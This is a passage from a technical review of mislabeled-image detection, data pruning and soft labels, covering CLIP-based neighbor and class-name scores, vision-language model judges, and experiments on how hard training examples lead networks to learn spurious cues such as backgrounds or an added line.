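Their local scores also use geometry that a simple vote doesn't use. One score chooses neighbors that lie in different directions from the image, so that near-duplicates don't each get a full vote, and gives more weight to the most similar ones. Another compares the diameter of an image's neighborhood with that of one built only from images with the same label. If the second is much wider, few nearby images share the label, and the label is less reliable.

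On CIFAR-10 and a set of skin-lesion images, the local scores worked best when most labels were correct, and the cluster scores worked best under heavy noise. A cluster averages over many more images than a neighborhood does, so random errors affect its score less. Bozkurt and Ortega judged the scores by the accuracy of a classifier that weighted its votes by reliability. This is indirect evidence about detection, since a score can improve the votes without identifying individual errors well.

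### Comparing an image with the names of the classes

CLIP can also check a label without using neighboring images, because it has a second network that embeds text in the same space as images. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, embed "a photo of a" followed by each class name and find the phrase closest to the image. They flag the image if that phrase names a different class from the recorded one. Choosing a class this way is called zero-shot classification because the network gets no labeled examples of the task.

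Label errors in other images don't affect this check, even when they cluster together, but it does depend on how well CLIP separates the classes. It worked well when the wrong labels were random, since the embedding of a truck image labeled "frog" is far from the embedding of the phrase for frogs. It did much worse when the wrong label was the most similar class according to a trained network. Crocodiles and alligators, for example, have similar embeddings, and CLIP often confuses them, so the check flags correct labels along with wrong ones.

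Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, combine the class names with neighbors. Their score adds three distances:

s = d(image, label) + β · sₙ + γ · sₘ.

The first term is the distance between the image and the text of its label. The second, sₙ, averages the distance between the image's label and the labels of similar images. The third, sₘ, averages the distance between the image and other images with similar labels. The weights β and γ can be set from a few hundred checked examples or left at fixed values.

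Within sₙ and sₘ, a neighbor counts for less if its own image and label don't match. This could help when similar images share a wrong label. For example, if ten deer in a group are labeled "horse" but CLIP places them closer to "deer", they count less toward the label "horse". The weighting would not help with classes that CLIP itself confuses. On three of four classification datasets, the method beat every training-free competitor tested, by up to 3.4 points of AUROC, the probability that a random mislabeled image gets a more suspicious score than a random correctly labeled one.

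### Scores for general difficulty and for rarity

The methods described so far look for conflicts between an image and its label, while others estimate how difficult the image will be to learn. In *Exploring Learning Complexity for Efficient Downstream Dataset Pruning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe that images a network learns early can also be classified by a network with fewer parameters. They imitate a weaker network by setting some of a pretrained network's weights to zero, starting with the smallest.

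For each damaged version of the network, they compute the average features of every class and use these averages to classify the images. The distortion-based score is an image's average loss over a random selection T of damage levels:

DLC(x, y) = (1/|T|) Σₜ ℓ(fₜ(x), y).

A clear photograph of a dog stays close to the average dog even when most of the network's weights are removed, so its score is low. An image that only the nearly intact network classifies correctly gets a higher score.

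To check the score, Jiang and colleagues also trained a network for 50 epochs and added up each image's loss. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.51 over five datasets. This is well below the 0.89 between the forgetting counts of two training runs, although they call it high, and individual images can still rank very differently on the two measures. The score's main advantage is that it was 35 times faster to compute than the training-based methods in their comparison. Like other losses, it doesn't separate the causes of hardness, because it uses the loss on the recorded label.

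Zero-shot coreset selection ignores labels entirely. A coreset is a small subset meant to stand in for the whole dataset. Griffin and colleagues embed every image with CLIP and a small network trained on ImageNet, which together give 1,280 numbers per image. They then repeat four steps many times:

1. Pick two of the 1,280 dimensions at random.
2. Draw a random point in those two dimensions, most often near the middle of the data but sometimes near the edge.
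3. Give one point to the image closest to it.
4. Take away one point in total from that image's 1,000 nearest neighbors, with nearly all of the penalty falling on the closest ones.

An image alone in a large region gains many points and loses few, while near-duplicates lower one another's scores. The method keeps the images with the highest totals, so it favors rare images. It cannot detect wrong labels, because a dog image gets the same score whether it is labeled "dog" or "wolf". It also cannot distinguish a rare member of a class from an outlier that belongs to no class, since both lie far from other images.

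The later version of the paper, *Zero-Shot Coreset Selection via Iterative Subspace Sampling*, reports how long it took to choose three subsets of CIFAR-100.

| Method | What it does first | Laptop | One GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot selection | Embeds the images | 6,853 s | 200 s |
| TDDS | Trains on the full dataset | 188,296 s | 1,541 s |
| ELFS | Groups the images and trains on made-up labels | Not possible | 7,908 s |

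The zero-shot method was 27.5 times faster than TDDS on the laptop, 7.7 times faster on the GPU, and 39.6 times faster than ELFS. When the time to train the final classifier is included, it was only 2.1 to 2.7 times faster than TDDS on the GPU. A larger saving may come from labeling, because a user who wants to keep 5,000 of 50,000 images has to label only those 5,000.

The training-free scores differ in what they need and in the kind of hard image they find.

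| Score | Uses recorded labels? | What it mainly finds |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor vote or ranking | Yes | Label conflict, including some look-alikes |
| Distance to the class center | Yes | Label conflict and rarity together |
| Cluster center and the cluster's labels | Yes | Label conflict, with less effect from random errors |
| Distance to the class name | Yes | Label conflict and look-alikes |
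| Distortion-based score | Yes | Any difficulty in matching the label |
| Zero-shot coreset score | No | Rarity |

None of them isolates ambiguity. An evenly split neighborhood is the closest sign, but images near the border between two classes can have split neighborhoods even when people agree on their labels.

### Comparison with scores from training

Zhu and colleagues compared their neighbor-ranking method with several detectors that train on the noisy labels. On human labeling errors in CIFAR-10, neighbor ranking had an F1 of 83%, compared with 56% for confident learning and 55% for TracIn, which measures how much an image's own gradient lowers its loss. Part of this gap came from the features. When all the methods used the same CLIP embeddings, neighbor ranking scored 87%, TracIn 82% and confident learning 70%. With those embeddings, neighbor ranking and TracIn tied at 79% on CIFAR-100.

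Srikanth and colleagues ran the most useful independent comparison, in which every method started from CLIP. The table gives F1 scores in percent. "Similar class" means that 10% of the labels were changed to the wrong class to which a trained network assigned the highest probability.

| Method | GPU hours | CIFAR-10, human errors | CIFAR-10, similar class | CIFAR-100, human errors | CIFAR-100, similar class |
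|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0.1 | 77 | 63 | 78 | 33 |
| Neighbors | 2 | 88 | 80 | 77 | 50 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 2 | 87 | 90 | 74 | 58 |
| TracIn | 10 | 91 | 91 | 77 | 62 |
| Confident learning | 40 | 88 | 85 | 74 | 58 |

The training-free methods match or come close to the best trained method on human errors with a fraction of the computation, but they fall well behind it on confusions between similar classes. The linear classifier in the third row is a compromise. It trains only one layer on top of fixed embeddings and then applies confident learning, which also takes a fraction of the computation but still requires fitting a small model to the noisy labels.

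The comparison gives the trained methods some advantage. Srikanth and colleagues used a correctly labeled validation set to decide when to stop training the networks, and a user cleaning a dataset may not have one. TracIn also used a cutoff from confident learning and did much worse without it.

They conclude that neighbor voting succeeds mostly because of CLIP and the repeated random alterations, since comparing images with class names works almost as well. Their numbers only partly support this. They report an average advantage of 2.3 points for neighbors in the text, but the advantages in their table average 6.4 points across eight results. For similar classes the advantage is 17 points on both datasets, so neighbors evidently help when class names are hard to tell apart.

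More recent work has not settled the comparison. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) covers only scores collected during ordinary training and deliberately leaves out methods that need large pretrained networks. Trained detectors have also improved. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Tran and Yong, 2026) scores each image using its gradients in a finished model. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, this score separates wrong from correct labels with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, even after the model has memorized nearly all the errors. In the same models, the AUROC of loss and gradient length drops to between 0.73 and 0.76. Memorization does not affect neighbor voting, but this result reduces its advantage over detectors that use a finished model.

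### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image in text, so its answer can indicate that the image shows two classes or none, which a distance cannot. Guo used two such models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it.

| Images | Number | Labels that are wrong | Precision | Recall |
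|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, selected because classifiers fail on them | 486 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, chosen at random | 292 | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images taken from ImageNet | 301 | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 140 | 10% | – | 0.07 |

The percentages imply that the judges rejected about 11% of the correct labels among the selected images and only about 3% among the random ones. Precision was still lower on the random images because wrong labels are much rarer there, so correct labels rejected by mistake make up a larger share of everything flagged.

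Recall is the bigger problem. On ImageNet-A, the judges found one of the 14 wrong labels that Guo's volunteer had identified. With so few errors, the true recall could be as high as about a third, and the volunteer may have made mistakes too, but recall is still very unlikely to match the 0.68 measured on the selected ImageNet images. Guo also tried to correct the judges' count on ImageNet-A using the error rates measured on those images. The corrected estimate was 0% to 3% wrong labels, compared with 10% from the volunteer's labels. A user therefore has to measure the judges' accuracy on the same kind of images they will check.

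These models are better suited to confirming suspected label errors than to searching a whole dataset for them. On the selected images, 86% of their rejections agreed with ReImageNet. ReaL, the older human relabeling, had a precision of only 68% on the same images by the same measure, but a higher recall of 81%. An image that both judges accept may still have a wrong label.

Smaller models have further problems. Pang and colleagues asked four of them to choose labels from a list. One answered "snake" when the options included "sea snake" and "garter snake". Another gave "apple" as a label for an oak tree, and a third chose "reel" for a porcupine instead of answering "none" when no option fitted. Vague answers such as "snake" became more common as the list of classes grew. Three of the four models still had estimated accuracies of 79% to 86% on a sample of ImageNet images, but the reference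 answers came from a vote among the models themselves.

### When similarity follows the background

All methods that use embeddings assume that similar embeddings mean similar objects. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show that this assumption can fail on Waterbirds. They looked for pairs of images with very similar embeddings, first using CLIP and then a network trained on Waterbirds. In the pairs they present, the backgrounds match but the birds look quite different. The CLIP pairs matter more here, because we would expect a network trained on Waterbirds to have learned the background.

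The Waterbirds group sizes show how much damage neighbor voting could do in the extreme case, where the background alone determines an image's neighbors. On land, 3,498 of 3,554 training images are labeled "landbird", so a waterbird there would almost always be outvoted. On water, 1,057 of 1,241 are labeled "waterbird", so a landbird there would be outvoted about 99.5% of the time. Neighbor voting would therefore flag all but about one of the 240 bias-conflicting images, and only about six others.

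Roder and Schweighofer's experiment showed that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on those 240 images. A mislabeled landbird on water would have mostly waterbirds as neighbors, so its "waterbird" label would match the vote. The method would then discard the most useful images and keep the misleading ones. Real embeddings also contain information about the bird, so the actual result should be less extreme, but a few example pairs do not show by how much.

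Other studies find the same tendency outside Waterbirds. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames in which a person performing one action appears against the background of another. CLIP predicted the person's action in 4% of cases and the background's action in 15%. When the background came from a weather forecast, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), railway tracks led CLIP to predict a locomotive or a bullet train even when the picture showed an unrelated object. Both results come from comparing images with class names, so that method has this weakness too.

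The strength of the effect depends on the network. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) examined pairs of images that are similar according to CLIP but not according to DINO, a relative of DINOv2, and pairs for which the reverse is true. CLIP tended to match images by the type of object or any text in them, while DINO responded more to color. Because the two networks disagree on all these pairs, the results show that CLIP relies on objects more than DINO does, but they don't rule out that CLIP also relies on backgrounds.

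One possible remedy is to embed only the object. Sieberichs and colleagues cropped each object to its bounding box before looking for neighbors, which removes most of the scene, but someone must first draw the boxes. Another is to choose which kind of similarity the embeddings emphasize. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) adjusts CLIP's embeddings toward a chosen criterion, such as a dog's breed, its pose or the background. In its examples, steering toward the background retrieves similar scenes that may contain different objects. The adjustment separates the criteria only partly, since some of the same cars appear among the nearest neighbors under several of them.

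## Does a model become more accurate when hard examples are kept or dropped?

Researchers usually drop the easiest images to save computation and drop the hardest ones to clean a dataset. Either choice can raise or lower accuracy on ordinary test images, depending mostly on why the hard images are hard and how many images remain.

### Rare images that a network has to memorize

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested an explanation of why memorizing training labels can make a network more accurate. Many classes have a long tail of rare kinds of picture, such as a bee seen from below. If the training set contains only one picture of that kind, the other pictures don't help a network predict its label, but the network can memorize the label and apply it to a similar test image. Memorizing a wrong label has no such benefit, but a single unusual picture isn't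 enough to determine whether its label is wrong. As long as most labels are right, a network is more accurate if it memorizes all such pictures than if it memorizes none.

To test this, they measured the influence of one training image i on one test image j:

infl(i, j) = P(h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, trained with i) − P(h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, trained without i).

This is the memorization score from earlier, except that the prediction is for a test image x′ⱼ with label y′ⱼ. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100 and compared the networks whose samples included image i with those whose samples did not, so each run adds to the estimate for every image.

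In 1,015 pairs of training and test images from the same class, a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs include 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which depend on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This drop accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the memorized images helped mainly with a few similar test images.

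The 2.5-point loss probably overstates how much accuracy would fall on new images, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their influence on this test set. Near-duplicates also contribute. When a training image's influence on a test image was above 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 40 points, and most of those pairs show similar objects in different photographs.

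On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorized images included mislabeled ones as well as rare ones, but as a group they still helped accuracy more than a random sample did.

### Difficult photographs from camera traps

Hard images can also help when people disagree about them. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of 17 kinds of animal from automatic cameras in Kenya, each labeled by 12 volunteers. The team built three training sets with 700 images per species. The first used only labels that all 12 volunteers agreed on, the second required at least 90% agreement (11 of 12), and the third required at least 66% (8 of 12).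 The test set was about 10,000 photographs labeled by an expert.

The networks trained with the 66% threshold were the most accurate overall, and their lead was largest on the photographs that volunteers disagreed about most. These photographs often show an animal that is far away, poorly lit or partly out of the frame. Networks trained only on unanimously labeled photographs have few of these to learn from. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the 66% threshold improved accuracy slightly even on the easiest photographs. Repeating the experiment with photographs from the Serengeti gave smaller differences in the same direction.

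The sets also differed in how many distinct photographs they contained. Five species had fewer than 700 unanimous photographs, so the team used some of them twice. The helmeted guineafowl, which improved most under the looser threshold, had only 351, so its improvement may come partly from having more distinct photographs. But buffalo also improved clearly, and it needed no repeats.

A label that 8 of 12 people chose is also much more reliable than one person's label on the same photograph. The looser threshold therefore added many difficult images but probably few wrong labels, and it still excluded the photographs with the least agreement. The result supports keeping difficult images whose labels come from a clear majority, but it doesn't show that a network benefits from careless labels or from labels that barely half of the volunteers would accept.

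The benefit did not carry over to a different dataset. Hockerts and colleagues trained networks on the Serengeti photographs with a strict or loose threshold for labels, then trained them further on the Kenyan photographs. The threshold used in the first stage made no consistent difference.

### The cost of wrong labels

Wrong labels can hurt accuracy far more than losing rare images does. Cho and colleagues replaced some of CIFAR-100's labels at random, used their DUAL score to decide which images to drop, and trained a network on the rest. The third column below gives the best result among the seven pruning levels they tried.

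| Wrong labels | Accuracy with all images kept | Best accuracy after dropping images | Accuracy with all images and correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.3% | 75.4% (30% dropped) | 78.9% |
| 30% | 58.3% | 72.7% (30% dropped) | 78.9% |
| 40% | 52.7% | 70.1% (50% dropped) | 78.9% |

With 20% wrong labels, dropping a random 30% of the images lowered accuracy to 61.8%, so the gain came from which images were dropped. Training on a selected 15,000 images gave 68.4%, higher than training on all 50,000 with the wrong labels included. The 75.4% in the first row is close to the 75.2% from a random 35,000 images with correct labels.

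These errors were random, which makes them the easiest kind to remove. Errors that depend on the image are harder to find, and some of them do more harm.

### Wrong labels that a network learns early

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, asked whether all wrong labels are equally harmful. They gave 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images wrong labels that depended on the picture, then trained a network on the full set. For each image they measured the learning time, which is the first epoch at which the network had predicted the recorded label twice in a row. They then sorted the mislabeled images by learning time and split them into five groups of 4,000.

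Next they added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labeled images and trained new networks from scratch. All five training sets were the same size, and about 12% of the labels in each were wrong. The group that the first network had learned earliest lowered test accuracy the most. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100.

The likely reason is that the early-learned images resemble the class they are wrongly assigned to. In a related experiment with 20% wrong labels, Yuan and colleagues compared two distances in the network's features early in training:

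r = (distance to the center of the wrong class) / (distance to the center of the true class).

The median r was 0.83 for the early-learned mislabeled images, and 54% of them were closer to the wrong class than to their own. For the other mislabeled images, the median was 3.9, and only 5% were closer to the wrong class. One early-learned image, labeled "ship", shows an airplane against a large area of sea. Another, labeled "orange", has a mostly orange background.

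If a network is already learning that pictures with a lot of sea are ships, it can use that rule to fit an airplane mislabeled "ship", and the rule also affects correctly labeled airplanes. Yuan and colleagues estimated how much individual training images raised the loss on correctly labeled validation images. Mislabeled images raised it on average whether they were learned early or late, but the 4,000 learned earliest raised it more (4.96) than the 4,000 learned latest (3.01). Correctly labeled images learned early lowered the loss, with an average of −2.22.

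The network fits these most damaging images early and with a low loss, so they are not hard examples. A filter that drops the images with the highest loss or EL2N would keep many of them. The share of wrong labels left after filtering is therefore an incomplete measure of how clean a dataset is.

To find such images, Yuan and colleagues use the network from a later stage of training to recheck the images learned early. Their method, Early Cutting, removes an image if this network confidently predicts a class other than the recorded label, its loss on that label is high, and the loss barely changes when the pixels change slightly. In a test with 40% image-dependent label errors, Early Cutting removed 300 more images than an earlier selection method. Of these, 91% had wrong labels, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%.

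That is a large gain for so few images, and I would treat its size with caution. With another kind of error, Early Cutting removed 161 images, fewer than half of them mislabeled, and accuracy also rose by 1.2 points. The gain does not follow the number of wrong labels removed, and the comparison does not report how much results vary between runs. The experiment with the five groups is better evidence that early-learned errors do more harm. Yuan and colleagues also warn that their method might remove correctly labeled images from rare classes in very unbalanced datasets.

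### When data are plentiful and when they are scarce

Even if every label is right, the best images to keep depend on how many there are. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked this out for a very simple classifier, the perceptron, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Each example x is a list of N random numbers. A "teacher" with weights T supplies the correct label, y = +1 or −1, according to the sign of T·x. A "student" has to recover the teacher's boundary from P labeled examples. The margin

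m = y (T·x)

is an example's distance from the boundary if T has length 1. Examples with large margins are easy, and examples with small margins are hard. The theory predicts that a student should keep the hard examples if P is large compared with N, and the easy ones if P is small.

A cruder student shows why easy examples help when data are scarce. Suppose it simply multiplies each example by its label and adds up the results. In the teacher's direction, every example adds its margin to the sum. In all other directions the examples are random and partly cancel out. If m̄ is the average margin, the angle θ between the sum and the teacher is roughly given by

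tan θ = √(N/P) / m̄,

and the share of new examples that the student gets wrong is θ/180°. Take 400 examples with N = 200 and keep half. The easy half has an average margin of 1.27, which gives an angle of 38° and an error rate of 21%. The hard half has an average margin of 0.32, which gives 72° and 40%. Examples close to the boundary contain almost no information about its general direction.

Now suppose the student has seen many examples and is only 2° away from the teacher. The two disagree only about examples between their boundaries, which make up 2/180, or about 1.1%, of random examples. The student already classifies the rest correctly and has little to learn from them. The useful examples are all close to the boundary, so keeping the examples with small margins selects them.

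In practice nobody knows the teacher, so the margins have to be estimated with a partly trained student. If that student is 10° off from the teacher, the theory predicts that pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its examples brings no further improvement. At 20°, the limit rises to 46%, so aggressive pruning needs accurate margin estimates.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard examples when they trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. Cho and colleagues' experiments on three datasets with their usual labels show where keeping the hardest images stops working. Each cell gives the accuracy after keeping the images with the highest EL2N, then the accuracy after keeping the same number of images chosen at random.

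| Dataset | Images per class before pruning | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | 70% dropped | 90% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 95.4% / 94.4% | 95.2% / 93.2% | 91.6% / 90.5% | 38.7% / 83.7% |
| ImageNet | about 1,280 | 72.2% / 72.2% | 67.2% / 70.3% | 48.8% / 66.7% | 12.9% / 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 77.1% / 75.2% | 69.0% / 71.7% | 34.6% / 64.9% | 8.9% / 45.1% |

On CIFAR-10, keeping the hardest images gives better accuracy than keeping a random selection until more than 70% of the dataset is removed. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, it is already worse than random selection when 50% is removed. ImageNet fits this pattern less well. It has more images per class than CIFAR-100, but keeping the hardest ones gives no advantage when 30% of the dataset is removed. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many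 uninformative images. Wrong labels could be another reason, since EL2N tends to rank mislabeled images among the hardest. Whether a dataset is large enough to benefit from keeping hard images seems to depend on the task as well as the number of images.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues, more pessimistically than Sorscher and colleagues, that pruning by score is generally unsuitable once 30% or less of the data remains. The last column of the table is consistent with this. Pretrained networks may be an exception, though. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, using 10% of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N. It did at least as well as when fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10.

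### Pruning when some labels are wrong

The perceptron theory assumes that the teacher labels every example correctly. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested pruning on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and artificial data, with correct labels and with 30% of the labels changed at random. They ranked images by EL2N and by forgetting events, averaged over ten networks, and removed more and more of the dataset until almost nothing was left.

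With the changed labels, keeping the hardest images made accuracy collapse because wrong labels made up a larger share of the images kept. For example, if 30% of the labels are wrong and all of them rank as hardest, the hardest half of the dataset has 60% wrong labels. When the hardest images were dropped first, accuracy initially rose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using EL2N to choose which images to drop first worked nearly as well as an ideal ranking that removed every wrong label before any correct one.

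It therefore makes sense to deal with wrong labels first, then apply the rule about data quantity to the remaining images. But the labels in this experiment were changed at random. Dropping the hardest images would catch far fewer of the mislabeled images that Yuan and colleagues describe, which models learn early.

Freese and Theunissen also found that when labels were correct and very few images were kept, a random selection beat both the hardest and the easiest images. They suggest that such a small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard images. Results from Cho and colleagues support this. When they dropped 90% of CIFAR-100, keeping the images with the highest EL2N scores (the hardest ones) gave 8.9% accuracy. A random choice gave 45.1%, and sampling by EL2N with a preference for easier images gave 54.0%.

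### Alternatives to dropping

Dropping an image discards the picture along with its label. Other options are to correct the label, give the image less weight in the loss, or use a soft label, which spreads the weight across several classes. These choices affect mislabeled, ambiguous and rare images differently.

| Treatment | Wrong label | Ambiguous image | Rare image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Removes the error and the picture | Loses an example of where two classes meet | May lose the only example of its kind |
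| Relabel | Turns the error into a useful example | May swap one defensible label for another | Keeps it, unless the new label is a mistake |
| Down-weight | Reduces the harm if the network doubts the label | Reduces the pull toward one class | Makes it harder to memorize |
| Soft label | Helps if some annotators chose the right class | Preserves the disagreement | Changes little if annotators agree |

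The CIFAR-100 results with random errors show how much relabeling could add. Training on all the images with correct labels, as perfect relabeling would allow, beat training on the best pruned dataset by 3.5 points when 20% of the labels had been wrong and by 8.8 points when 40% had been. A filter has to discard more images when more labels are wrong. Real relabeling would gain less, because the people or models doing it make mistakes.

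Down-weighting can happen inside the loss function. Generalized cross-entropy replaces the usual penalty −ln p with

ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability of the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual effect on the weights and an image with p = 0.01 keeps 4%. The formula treats a rare bee and a mislabeled one alike if the network gives both labels a probability of 0.01. An early-learned wrong label soon has a high p and keeps nearly its full weight.

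Yuan and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary training and with Early Cutting. In all columns, 40% of the labels are wrong.

| Training | CIFAR-10, random errors | CIFAR-10, image-dependent errors | CIFAR-100, random errors | CIFAR-100, image-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 82.8% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.0% | 83.1% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| Early Cutting | 91.8% | 90.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
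| Early Cutting, dropped images reused without labels | – | 95.5% | – | 75.4% |

Down-weighting helped much less against image-dependent errors than against random ones, as one would expect if the network learns many of the image-dependent errors early. Dropping did better throughout, but the comparison favors it because Yuan and colleagues used the known error rate to set the share of images to keep and trained two networks that learned from each other's predictions.

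In the last row, the dropped images return to training without their recorded labels. A method called MixMatch automatically relabels them using the network's own predictions. This added about five points on each dataset, but the new labels may not account for the whole gain, because MixMatch also trains on blends of different images, which can improve accuracy by itself.

None of this helps much with an ambiguous image, for which there is no single correct label to restore. A soft label s gives each class k a share sₖ, and the loss becomes

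ℓ = −Σₖ sₖ ln pₖ.

If 55% of people call an animal a dog and 45% call it a wolf, this loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for wolf. With the single label "dog", training pushes the dog probability toward 1. Peterson and colleagues gained one or two points by using labels that record how people's votes were split. That is a modest gain for about 51 votes per image, though CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous pictures.

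Xie and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit from one label per image. Their method makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. It treats the recorded label as a "yes" and the other classes as unknown, so the label "dog" is not automatically evidence against "wolf". To test it, they made ambiguous training images by blending two photographs or combining patches from four, then drew one label for each image at random according to each photograph's share of it. They did this with both CIFAR datasets, and the table gives the average over the four resulting training sets.

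| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 51.5% |
| Co-teaching (two networks select low-loss images for each other) | 56.1% |
| DivideMix (guesses new labels for suspicious images) | 60.7% |
| Separate questions for each class | 61.6% |

Selecting low-loss images helped here even though every label was defensible. The test images were ordinary, unblended photographs, so a network did not need to learn from the most confusing training images. In the camera-trap study, volunteers had disagreed little or not at all about roughly two thirds of the test photographs, and training on difficult images helped most on the few that had divided them. So dropping ambiguous images is probably safer when a classifier will be used mostly on clear ones.

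None of the comparisons between dropping hard examples and the alternatives reports accuracy on rare images separately. If a filter removes 1,000 mislabeled images and the only 50 images of an unusual kind, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on that kind falls sharply. Feldman and Zhang expect methods that limit memorization to most harm groups with few examples in the dataset.

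## Why can hard examples push a model toward spurious features?

Hard images can teach a network to rely on a spurious feature because using the feature is one way to lower their high loss.

### How strongly one image pulls on a cue

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a logistic model, a simple classifier for two classes. The model multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds the results to get a score f. Let y be +1 for a picture labeled "dog" and −1 for one labeled "wolf". The margin is m = y·f, which is positive when the prediction matches the label, and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

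Suppose the cue is a collar. The feature xₛ is 1 if the animal wears one and 0 if it does not, and wₛ is its weight. A training step on one image, with learning rate η, changes this weight by

Δwₛ = η · y · xₛ · 1/(1 + eᵐ).

The last factor is the probability that the model still gives to the class other than the recorded label. It determines how strongly the image changes the weight.

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Pull |
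|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.98 |

A collared dog with a margin of −1 therefore pulls on the collar's weight about as much as 40 collared dogs with a margin of 4. With two classes, the pull is proportional to EL2N, so ranking images by EL2N also ranks them by pull.

A hard image pushes the model toward a cue only if it contains the cue and the cue agrees with the recorded label. In the formula, an image without a collar has xₛ = 0 and does not affect the weight, while a wolf with a collar has y = −1 and lowers the weight. The bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds are also hard, but they push the model away from relying on the background.

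The hard images' share of the total pull also depends on how many images contain the cue. If all 5,000 dogs in a dataset wear collars and 100 of them are hard, the 4,900 easy dogs have a combined pull of 88 and the hard ones 73. If only 100 easy and 100 hard dogs wear collars, the hard ones supply 98% of the pull. Hard images should therefore matter most when the cue is uncommon. At the start of training, every margin is close to zero and every image has a pull of about 0.5, so the model can also learn the cue from easy images for a while.

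### Fitting an image through the cue or by memorization

Suppose a model has partly learned to tell dogs from wolves, and its training set includes a husky that looks more like a wolf than a dog. A positive score means "dog", and the core score is the part of the score that comes from the animal itself.

| Picture | Core score | Total if the collar's weight is 0 | Total if the collar's weight is 5 |
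|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog with a collar (training) | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Husky with a collar (training) | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Wolf with a radio collar (test) | −4 | −4 | 1 |

The model can classify the clear dog correctly without using the collar. If the core score stays the same, the model needs a collar weight above 1 to classify the husky correctly, and a weight of 5 to give the husky the same margin as the clear dog. At a weight of 5, the model misclassifies the wolf as a dog, even though the wolf's core score clearly indicates the right class.

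The model could also learn a better way to tell huskies from wolves, or memorize the husky from details that appear in no other picture, such as a particular fence. Memorizing it would leave the wolf's score unchanged. How much of the work the cue does depends on how many hard images share it. Suppose n equally hard images have the same cue with strength s, and each also has its own details, whose combined squared strength is e². If those details don't overlap between images, the cue's share of the first increase in each margin that comes from the cue and the private details together is

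n·s² / (n·s² + e²).

With s² = 1 and e² = 25, the cue accounts for 4% of the increase for a single image, 50% for 25 images and 80% for 100. Its share grows because all the images change the cue's weight together, while each image has to be memorized separately.

Hard images are one of several reasons a model may rely on a shortcut. A model can favor one even when no training image requires it. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies a linear task in which the core feature alone predicts every label. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins even after all predictions are correct. In a linear model, this favors the solution with the largest minimum margin for weights of a given total size. The paper proves that this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. In the same task,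 models that give all images the same margin depend only on the core feature.

### The CIFAR-10 line experiments

Mulchandani and Kim tested the effect of difficulty directly. They trained a small network (ResNet20) on unmodified CIFAR-10 and ranked the images of one class by difficulty, using EL2N after the tenth epoch. They then made two versions of the training set, one with a vertical line through the middle of the 100 easiest images of the class and one with the line through the 100 hardest. They drew the line by setting a strip of pixels in one color channel to its maximum value. In each version, the altered images make up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set.

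The researchers trained a new network on each version of the training set. They then added the line to every test image of a different class and counted how many the network assigned to the class that had the line in training. The network assigned almost none of them to that class if the line had been on the easiest training images, even when the line was wide, but nearly all of them if it had been on the hardest. The result for the easiest images also serves as a control, because it shows that the line does not cause these errors just by covering part of the picture.

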